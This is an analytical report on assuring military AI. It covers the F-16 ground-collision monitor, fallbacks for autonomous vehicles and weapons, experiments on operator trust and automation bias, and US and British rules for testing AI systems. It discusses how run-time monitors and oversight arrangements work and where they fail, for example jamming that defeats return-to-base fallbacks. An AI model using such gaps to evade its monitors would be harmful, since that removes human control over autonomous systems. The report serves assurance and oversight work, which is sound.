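The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment. It compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

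In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up at about the time of the third call and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

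Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. One save came during a steep strafing attack, so the system has worked in combat manoeuvres as well as in training turns. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The exact total matters little, because the pilots counted would probably have died without the system.

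The system's success rate is less certain. The laboratory states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. But Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe the 98% as a design aim based on past accidents. To measure the rate in service, the Air Force would also have to count the dives in which the system was off, failed or acted too late.

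Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. One pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. For this reason, the designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission.

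To define a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The pilots then rated their timing and anxiety. The designers concluded that a pull-up would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 2018 dive, the aircraft descended about 960 feet in 1.5 seconds, so an acceptable pull-up would have had to begin between roughly 3,260 and 2,300 feet. The standard doesn't show how often nuisance activations have occurred in service.

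By design, the system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or equipment the system needs has failed. Pilots can reduce the safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off.

Bad navigation data could lead a monitor to steer an aircraft into the ground, so the designers built in checks on the data. An F-16 crashed in South Korea in December 2023 after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. A monitor that depends on such a unit has to stop acting when the unit fails, which may be when the pilot most needs help.

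Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. A display symbol that shows when a pull-up is near helps pilots anticipate it, but could also help them fly closer to the ground.

Demand for the system continues to grow. The US Navy will fit it to two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation after one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, and that tests of new flight software followed in July. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported in December that Israel is buying the system for tens of millions of dollars.

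### Flight tests with AI in control

Test aircraft with an AI pilot usually carry a human pilot too. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a kit that lets an AI agent fly a standard F-16 without changes to the jet's core software. The human pilot uses a switch to choose between AI and human control. The first modified jet had flown by July 2026. Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* reports that tests with the AI agent in control have begun.

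In Simplex terms, the AI is the primary controller, and the pilot monitors it, decides when to switch and acts as the backup. The X-62A, an earlier test aircraft based on the F-16, used a similar arrangement when an AI agent flew it in dogfights in 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

That is encouraging but doesn't support a strong claim about safety. By the arithmetic for error-free trials, 20 flights without an intervention would show only that fewer than about one flight in seven needs one. A log of every pilot takeover in the new tests, with the reason and the height remaining, would be more useful.

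A pilot can recognise dangers that engineers did not program a monitor to detect, but needs time to do so. In a dive as steep as the one in 2018, the aircraft would lose almost 1,300 feet if the pilot took two seconds to notice and react. Pilots can also lose consciousness, so there is good reason for an AI test aircraft to have an automatic ground monitor as well as a pilot.

Uncrewed combat aircraft, such as the US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which first flew in 2025, have nobody on board to flip a switch, and a remote operator can do it only while the link works. The automatic monitor therefore has to cover more dangers, including other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and the limits it enforces can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the ground first and may let the aircraft cross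 the boundary. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

### Simpler fallbacks and their costs in combat

A fallback can be much simpler than an automatic pull-up. The common ones all have a price in combat.

| Fallback | What happens | Main cost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or circle | A ground vehicle halts or an aircraft flies a fixed loop | The vehicle becomes an easier target |
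| Area limit | The vehicle stays inside a mapped zone | It can't follow a target or escape across the boundary |
| Time limit | Permission to operate or attack expires | The mission may end just before it succeeds |
| Return to base | The vehicle goes home by a stored route | The unit loses the mission, and the route may reveal the base |
| Hand over to a person | An operator takes control | The operator needs a working link and enough time |
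| Manual procedures | Staff do the job without the tool | The work takes longer, and staff need to have kept in practice |

Hobbs and colleagues treat a stationary vehicle and a circling aircraft as standard safe states because neither is about to run into anything, but both can be dangerous when an enemy is nearby. A truck that stops in an ambush is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and an aircraft that circles within range of a missile battery is a predictable target. A monitor that checks only for collisions would record both fallbacks as successful. Designers need to choose the fallback for each phase of a mission, and in some phases continuing may be safest.

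Area limits also leave a drone less usable space than a map shows, because it must start turning before it reaches the boundary. For example, a drone that flies at 30 metres per second, takes one second to respond and needs 100 metres to turn away would have to begin responding 130 metres before the boundary. In a zone one kilometre wide, that leaves 740 metres between the points on either side where it must begin responding, before any allowance for errors in position.

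Losing the radio link is a common trigger for a fallback, and an enemy can cause it by jamming. If every drone returns to base when it loses contact, a jammer can stop an attack without shooting anything down. If the drones continue, nobody can call them off when a civilian bus appears. The Ukrainian modules that finish an attack after the link drops carry this risk. A commander might reasonably accept it for a drone already locked on to an isolated tank, but not for one still searching a town.

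Handing control to a person works badly when many vehicles need help at once. If snow causes ten vehicles to hand over to the same operator, who spends two minutes on each, the tenth waits 18 minutes. Each vehicle therefore needs another fallback while it waits, and the unit should test a handover by the whole group as well as by one vehicle.

Returning to manual procedures has a similar capacity problem. Staff in the DASH-2 exercise wrote plans far more slowly than the AI tools did. A headquarters that has cut staff because of the tools may not be able to handle the work when the tools fail.

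A low self-confidence score could trigger any of these fallbacks, but then the fallback would depend on the score being right. A broken link or an expired time limit is much easier to verify.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller can do the job without a complex one, because a monitor adds cost, needs testing, and introduces parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack.

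### A tank or an ambulance

A monitor can compare an altimeter reading with a limit, but no instrument measures whether a vehicle is a tank or an ambulance. To check that classification, a monitor would need to recognise vehicles, which is the task the original system may be getting wrong. Snow, unfamiliar angles and missing training data could cause errors in the monitor too. The Simplex proof would still guarantee that the weapon acted on the monitor's output, but not that the output was correct.

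Self-driving cars have an easier version of this problem because they can often brake safely for anything solid in their path without identifying it. A weapon that never fired at anything solid would be safe but useless, because its targets are solid too.

One response is to check the first system with a second that uses different sensors or methods. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex design from control to perception, notes that duplicate systems can share design faults, and that different algorithms or sensors reduce shared failures. A radar check could block an attack if it showed that a supposed tank was the size of a van. But requiring both systems to agree also means missing more real tanks. If two detectors each recognise 90% of tanks and make independent errors, both will recognise only 81%.

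A second sensor helps tell an ambulance from an armoured troop carrier only if it measures something that differs between them. Some armies build both on the same chassis. The two may look almost identical on radar, and the only difference visible to a camera may be a red cross, which mud can hide. In that case, agreement between radar and camera shows that the object is an armoured vehicle, but gives little evidence of whether attacking it is lawful.

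Restricted zones turn part of the problem back into one that a simple monitor can handle. The monitor can compare a weapon's aim point with a map and block any attack within 500 metres of a hospital. A stricter rule allows attacks only inside an area that people have recently checked for civilians. The monitor can enforce either rule reliably if its position data are good, but the map can be wrong or out of date, and it can't show everything that moves. An ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers five kilometres in six minutes, so a zone that was clear when checked may not be clear when the weapon arrives.

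Cross-checks against other data can catch some of these cases. Software could compare a target's position with the reported positions of friendly units, aid convoys and ambulances, and block the attack if it finds a match. It should not treat the lack of a match as permission to attack, because an ambulance crew may not have reported its position or jamming may have blocked the report.

Limits on quantity are cruder but easier to enforce. If a system may nominate only four targets before a person reviews the results, it can make at most four mistakes before the review, even if a new camera angle makes most of its answers wrong and it reports 90% confidence each time. The limit works only if the reviewer has some independent way to find out what the targets were.

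## Experiments on operators who are told how confident a system is

When people can see how confident a system is, they usually rely on it more when its confidence is high and less when it is low. Their decisions improve only if the confidence is accurate and they can do better than the system on the low-confidence cases. Researchers have found improvements among pilots and people supervising a simulated robot, but not in a task where people and the AI struggled with the same cases.

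### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tail, and the two stalls call for roughly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who trusts a wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw continually updated information about its confidence.

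The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. An overall accuracy figure is less useful because it is the same on every approach. An aid that is right 95% of the time on two thirds of approaches and 50% of the time on the rest is right 80% of the time overall. A pilot who knows only the 80% figure will trust the aid too little on most approaches and far too much on the others.

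Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to real operations, because professionals were doing a version of their own job. But a pilot finds out within seconds whether a recovery is working, while an analyst who labels a truck in a drone image may never find out if the label was right. The display could also have done harm if the aid's confidence had stayed high while its accuracy fell, as happened in the Air Force missile test.

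### A score that changed reliance but not results

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions, choosing each time between their own answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people.

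Workers who saw the AI's confidence scores used its answer significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who saw no scores used it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The scores had the same effect when workers had to decide whether to delegate to the AI without seeing its answer. The researchers had checked that the scores matched the AI's real accuracy, so the workers were right to follow them. Yet their final predictions were no more accurate than those of workers who saw no scores.

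Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the same cases were hard for the AI and the workers. On average, the AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%. The workers did slightly worse than the AI even on the cases where it was least sure. When the AI was confident, most workers already agreed with it, so seeing a high confidence score could change few of their answers.

The same problem could arise in a targeting cell. Suppose a tool marks 100 detections as doubtful and is right about 55 of them. An analyst who looks at the same blurred pictures might get 50 right, so handing the cases to that analyst would add five errors. An analyst with a second camera angle might get 80 right, which would remove 25 errors. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers this kind of advantage by withholding marital status from the AI, but the AI did almost as well without it, and the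 workers' results didn't improve significantly.

An operator's skill also affects whether intervening helps. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 people supervised an exploring robot. Novices who intervened did worse than experienced participants, and in some scenarios worse than the robot did alone. Nineteen participants rated their confidence in intervening, and the average was 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for people with intermediate experience and 6.8 for experts. The groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests that a unit shouldn't choose who takes over by how confident people say they are.

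Explanations did not help either. Zhang and colleagues showed nine more workers a chart of how each fact had raised or lowered the AI's prediction. These workers relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level, as if they had seen no extra information, though nine people are too few to rule out a benefit.

Some experiments make confidence displays look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues discuss one by Lai and Tan, in which an AI detected deception with 87% accuracy and people alone managed 51%. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people follow the AI more often improves the results, even if they also accept more of its wrong answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites another experiment in which people decided more accurately when researchers presented an AI as more confident than it was, possibly for the same reason. Exaggerating an AI's confidence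 to get this benefit would be dangerous in war, because the AI may lose its advantage in a new theatre while people keep following it out of habit.

### Robots that report their chances

Robot supervisors, unlike the census workers, can take the controls or call off the task. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, asked 155 online participants to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, and they could also abort. A crater ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the self-driving robot off course.

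Before some tasks, the participants saw a report such as "good confidence" or "very bad confidence". The software based these phrases on simulated runs of the task for one group and picked them at random for another. Everyone also did some tasks without a report.

Participants failed significantly less often with the genuine reports than with none. They also aborted more often, so some of the improvement came from people giving up before the robot reached a crater. This made sense under the scoring. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing but only 3 for aborting, so someone who planned to let the robot drive should have aborted if its chance of success was below 40%. A commander whose troops are out of ammunition might accept much worse odds when deciding whether to send the truck.

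Participants also did more of the driving after unfavorable reports and left more to the robot after favorable ones. Their stated trust rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Accurate reports would not necessarily raise trust overall, since they should lower it on hard tasks as well as raise it on easy ones. More troublingly, participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a robot that assesses itself badly could lead its operator to take over needlessly or stay out when help is needed.

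Related studies had similar results, though they come from the same research group. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, report that self-assessments improved performance and increased trust in an online navigation study. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment with their simulated delivery truck in which reports slightly increased trust. They take the small size of the increase as a sign that supervisors were matching their expectations to what the robot could do, instead of trusting any robot that came with a report. They mention similar findings from a study with real hardware, where participants could see the physical consequences of success and failure.

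The group also tried updating the robot's confidence reports during a drive. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes ten demonstration runs in which a cardboard box blocked a real robot's path. The robot stopped, and its software reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, the software reported "very good confidence" and the robot finished the route on its own. But the supervisor was one of the researchers, so the runs show only that the handover works technically. McGuirl and Sarter's 20-year-old experiment is still better evidence that updates during a task help the person who receives them.

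### Automation bias among civilians and cadets

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a system's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. A tool that reports high confidence in a wrong answer encourages both errors, because it gives bad advice without a warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on military advice, measured how often people switched answers after receiving advice. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw each picture of a partly hidden aircraft for 10 or 7 seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers described some of these advisers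 as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice aircraft wrong also switched after AI advice more often (more than 25% of the time) than those who got them all right (18%).

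Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. To measure automation bias directly, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked only at rounds in which an AI gave wrong advice and participants could see enough of the aircraft to recognise the error. They ran the same test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

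Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it. The groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%, about what they would get by guessing. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Statistical adjustment can reduce the effect of such differences, but a fairer test would train some cadets and not others.

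The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed confidence. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, but the label did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers decided that at random. Officers who learn to respect test results therefore also need to ask whether the tests covered the conditions they are in.

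The paper also probably misreads its data when it reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, a figure that would suggest strong distrust of algorithms. For the cadets, the figure is 229 of 516 trials. The advice was right in about half of the 516, so they would have rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. But they usually identified the aircraft correctly in practice, so in many of the 229 trials they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

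The West Point cadets in the experiment will become officers, but they don't yet have years of experience as operators, and a wrong answer in a 12-minute survey puts no lives at risk. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when no alert appears. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services. Those tests should also show participants a confidence score that changes from case to case, because officers can't work out which current answers to doubt from a description of past testing.

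### Time pressure, workload and false warnings

An operator who receives a warning may correct an error or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The table shows the results of 100 warnings, using made-up rates. An operator with enough time corrects 80% of the real errors and replaces 10% of the right answers with wrong ones. For a rushed operator, the rates are 50% and 15%. The last column assumes enough time, but half as many real errors among the warnings.

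| | Enough time | Rushed | More false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors among 100 warnings | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Effect on total errors | 8 fewer | 2 more | 1 more |

The warning system is equally accurate in the first two columns, but it helps only the operator who has time to use it. This is a reason to test warnings at the speed of real operations. Zhang and colleagues made their workers wait 10 seconds before submitting a prediction, whereas Horowitz and Kahn gave people at most 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to switch answers. Those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden aircraft, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from time pressure and how much from the worse picture.

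High workload may also make people less inclined to check. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), participants rated their overall trust in a robot teammate at 4.5 on average under a low workload and 5.5 under a high one. The ratings varied a lot between people, and someone who reports more trust won't necessarily ignore a warning. But if busy operators do trust their tools more, they will be less careful when they have more decisions to make.

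When warnings arrive faster than even a careful operator can check them, it is better to start with those where an error would do the most harm than to take them in the order they arrive. A warning about a possible ambulance matters more than one about a possible decoy.

Frequent false warnings were a problem for a team in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, explain that the team had to accept a high false-alarm rate for the robots' detectors to find enough objects in unfamiliar places. A person reviewed every detection before the team submitted it. Sending them all would have overwhelmed the reviewer, so software on the robots tracked where each detected object was and sent far fewer reports.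 Raising the alarm threshold instead would have made the detectors less sensitive. A military system could similarly group warnings when one strange vehicle appears in hundreds of video frames.

Robinson and colleagues also ran 16 search missions with real robots, some with an operator and some without. Teams with an operator found more objects but were slower to respond to information from the robots. Human review can therefore be worthwhile but take time that a unit under fire doesn't have.

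### Whether a track record is the right basis for trust

In the experiments so far, somebody could eventually check whether the system was right. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that reliability is the wrong standard for much of what commanders now want from AI. He accepts it for tools that identify enemy vehicles, because people can verify the answers and retrain a faulty model. He argues that it doesn't suit plans and forecasts of enemy intent, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

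Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no such answer. For mysteries, he wants commanders to judge "fit", meaning how well the whole team of people and machines copes with its surroundings. They would ask whether the team picks up the relevant information, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when events contradict them. They would repeat these questions in each round of decisions to notice when the team's understanding starts to drift.

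He also uses an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. Experiments give this some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy.

But operators who pay less attention can still let fewer errors through if their tool is more accurate. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time and its alert operators catch 60% of the errors. Eight errors get through in every 100 cases. If a better tool is wrong 2% of the time and its complacent operators catch only 10% of the errors, fewer than two get through. But if conditions change and both tools become wrong 75% of the time, the alert operators let 30 errors through and the complacent ones about 68. This is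 a good reason to keep operators in practice and to watch for changing conditions, but not to prefer a worse tool.

The best case for keeping reliability as the test is that a staff can check many forecasts as a group, just as testers check confidence scores. After giving 200 nights a 70% chance of an attack, it can count on how many of them an attack came. The staff can also check a plan's claims about how long a convoy will take, how much fuel it needs and whether a bridge can carry a tank, so it can reject a physically impossible plan without knowing the enemy's intentions.

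Fit is also harder to measure than Pfaff suggests. A commander can tell whether a team's explanations are improving only by repeatedly comparing them with what happened, which amounts to building a track record. Without that record, a fluent but wrong system could seem to fit very well. Conlon and colleagues' participants tended to follow the robot's reports even when the software had picked them at random, so a user's impression that a system makes sense is weak evidence that it does.

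Pfaff's objection is still strong where records are scarce or misleading. A war may offer only a few chances to predict a major offensive, and the enemy may change its methods after each one. Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a tool warns of an ambush and the convoy takes another road, the ambush may never happen, and the warning would count as a false alarm in a simple tally. Careful record-keeping can't fully solve this, because nobody sees what would have happened on the first road.

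The most sensible approach is to require a track record for every output that can be scored and to use Pfaff's questions for the rest. A planning tool that often gets travel times wrong should fail evaluation before anyone debates its predictions of the enemy's intentions. If its travel times are accurate, commanders can trust those, but its predictions about the enemy still need their own track record or a commander willing to treat them as guesses.

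## How militaries test AI tools before and after fielding

The first unit to use a new tool has to rely on what testers found, because the tool has no record in the field. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The Academies urged the Air Force to put one senior official in charge and to keep testing throughout a system's life. Britain and the US Defense Department have since put much of such a process in writing. Britain published its rules in November 2024, and the Defense Department followed with a manual that December and two guidebooks in 2025, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*.

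### Which rules apply to which tools

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US Defense Department policy on weapons that select targets or help an operator select them. Developers must test these weapons realistically against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete each attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing.

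A simple monitor can enforce the limits on time and area, but other limits are harder to enforce. A weapon that testers approved only for clear weather would have to detect that snow is falling. A weapon that has lost its radio link can't consult an operator, so it has to end the attack.

The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. It sets no maximum error rate, and officials decide how much confidence is sufficient. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is in an exempt group, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent case. The testing rules still apply under a waiver, but the senior officials no longer check that they were followed.

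*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives detailed US procedures for operational testing. Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024). Similar software can come under one document and not another.

| Tool | Directive 3000.09 | US manual | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector on an unarmed surveillance drone | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same detector choosing targets for a munition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
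| Weapon whose software learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language model that drafts battle plans | No | No | Yes |

The US manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned by trial and error still has to pass realistic tests under the directive, but the manual has no procedure for testing it. Britain's rules are broader, but one part of them, the risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936, is not publicly available, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*.

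NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to JSP 936. A common standard could spare allies from repeating each other's checks. British rules require a senior officer to be satisfied that an ally's tool meets British policy before British forces use it.

The 2023 version of the US directive still appears to be in force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Defining Autonomy* that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and news coverage up to early December mentions no published replacement. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent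 friendly fire. He was responding partly to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Testing takes time, so an official in a hurry could easily count it as one of those barriers.

### Conditions of use and hidden test data

A project team building a tool to find armoured vehicles and missile launchers in drone video, for example, first has to write down the conditions in which the tool should work. The British rules call these its operational design domain. They might include heights up to 3,000 metres, camera angles between 20 and 60 degrees below the horizon, and farmland without snow. With such a list, an operator of the Air Force's missile-recognition program could have seen that a nearly overhead view was outside the approved conditions, even though the program reported 90% confidence.

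Under JSP 936, the team must also set performance targets and show how the tool responds to inputs it might reasonably encounter outside the listed conditions. If the tool replaces human analysts, the target may be to do at least as well as they did. That comparison needs care, because a tool and an analyst can each find 85% of vehicles but miss different ones. For example, the analyst might miss distant trucks while the tool misses every launcher under a net.

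Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Five conditions with four settings each give 1,024 combinations. Testers can choose 16 of these so that every pair of settings from different conditions occurs together once. This is a form of combinatorial testing, which the US manual lists among its example methods. But if the detector fails only when snow, a steep angle and a thermal camera coincide, the 16 set-ups would probably miss the fault, because they include only a quarter of all three-way combinations.

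Next, US testers set aside images that the developers never see, in addition to a set of test images that both groups share. The independent set has no images in common with the developers' sets and includes both familiar and unfamiliar examples. In Britain, a separate team verifies the model, if possible with separately collected data. Those data should include cases within the approved conditions, at their edge and beyond them.

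Hiding the images matters because developers choose among many versions of a model. Suppose they try 20 versions on 400 images, and every version is really 80% accurate. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 84% by luck. On images not used to choose it, that version should score about 80%.

A hidden test set can still be too easy. If testers pick it at random from the same drone flights as the training images, near-identical frames end up in both, and a high score is little evidence of how the tool will do over a new valley. Testers also can't include a launcher they don't know exists. They can keep a known vehicle out of training and use it as a stand-in for an unknown one, as Awais and colleagues did with ship types, but a good result with one missing type is little evidence of how the tool will handle another.

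### The model alone and inside the larger system

Testers can run the model on the hidden images without a drone. The US Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, provides open-source libraries for testing image-recognition models, so each program doesn't have to build its own. Testers can use them, for example, to simulate blur or a different sensor and find the point where accuracy drops.

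The US manual lists accuracy, precision and recall among the measures to report, but none of these uses the confidence score. If operators will see that score, testers should also compare it with accuracy under each condition. These made-up results from 1,000 hidden images show why.

| Condition | Images | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual angle, no snow | 800 | 94% | 95% |
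| Usual angle, snow | 150 | 88% | 80% |
| Overhead | 50 | 90% | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 92.9% | 89.5% |

The tool's confidence is about 3 percentage points too high overall, but 60 points too high on images taken from overhead. The test included only 50 overhead images, so the 30% accuracy measured on them could be off by about 13 points either way, but even 43% would be far below the tool's confidence. The unit now knows to ignore the confidence score when the camera points straight down, which the overall figures would not have shown.

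The results apply only to the trained model that testers examined. The manual warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, as happened when Rainey and colleagues trained 50 radar networks.

A detector that does well in tests can perform poorly once engineers install it on a drone. They may have to shrink the model to fit a small processor, or compress the video to suit a weak radio link. US testers must therefore evaluate the model together with the rest of the system, and British teams must analyse any differences between the test set-up and the final one.

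Other components add their own errors. Suppose the detector identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, the drone puts 90% of them in the right place on the map, and a database attaches the right military unit to 90%. If the errors are unrelated, only about 77% of reports are right in every respect. Later components can also distort confidence. If the detector mistakes the same hay bale for a launcher in 40 successive frames, tracking software may treat the frames as 40 separate confirmations.

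The think tank CNAS (2025) also says that technical measures of one module may not correspond directly to how well the system performs in operations. It advises program offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators. For this drone, a useful measure might be the number of correct reports, with accurate locations, that reach an analyst within two minutes. A more accurate detector could lower that number if it ran too slowly.

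### Trials with operators

In a realistic trial, soldiers use the tool in the field while another unit tries to hide vehicles from it. The US manual requires testers to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected conditions, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* recommends testing for "calibrated trust" during development, when changes are still cheap. People have calibrated trust when they rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies.

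The fewer errors a tool makes, the harder it is to measure how often operators catch them. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, 200 detections contain about four errors, and a trial in which operators catch three of them proves little. Testers could plant 40 errors instead. If operators caught 24, their true catch rate would probably be between 45% and 75%. But when one report in five is wrong, operators soon become suspicious, so the trial would probably overstate the share of errors they would catch after three months with a tool that is rarely wrong.

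The unit hiding the vehicles should get more than one attempt, because the first time it can only guess what confuses the detector. Testers can then show it which vehicles the detector missed and let it try again. If the detector performs much worse on the second attempt, that would suggest a real enemy could adapt quickly too. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", which a single round does not test well because the unit has no chance to learn from the results.

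Even a good trial leaves some conditions untested. The opposing unit may not have the enemy's vehicles, and a training area usually has few of the buses, tractors and ambulances found near targets in populated areas. The trial may therefore show how many tanks the tool finds but reveal little about how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks.

### Monitoring in service

After fielding, the people responsible for a British system must monitor its surroundings and performance, and take it out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. In the United States, testers must make it possible to promptly detect changes in the data, and must support ways to disengage the system or go back to an earlier version. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the approving officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring arrangement exists.

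None of this specifies how often systems must be checked. JSP 936 calls only for monitoring at an "appropriate rate". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and argues that Britain has yet to make this duty concrete.

A unit could use a simple sampling rule to decide when to stop using a detector. Suppose the detector was right 90% of the time in trials. Each day an analyst checks 20 random detections against another source, so a batch of 100 takes five days. The unit stops using the detector if 16 or more of the 100 are wrong. A batch has about a 4% chance of triggering a stop if accuracy is still 90%, and about a 99% chance if accuracy has fallen to 75%.

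The same rule would often miss a failure on one kind of vehicle. If launchers make up 5 of the 100 detections and the tool now gets all of them wrong, the unit would reach 16 errors only about a third of the time. The unit should therefore check extra examples of rare and important targets. Checking detections also can't reveal vehicles the tool missed, so someone has to search some of the unflagged video.

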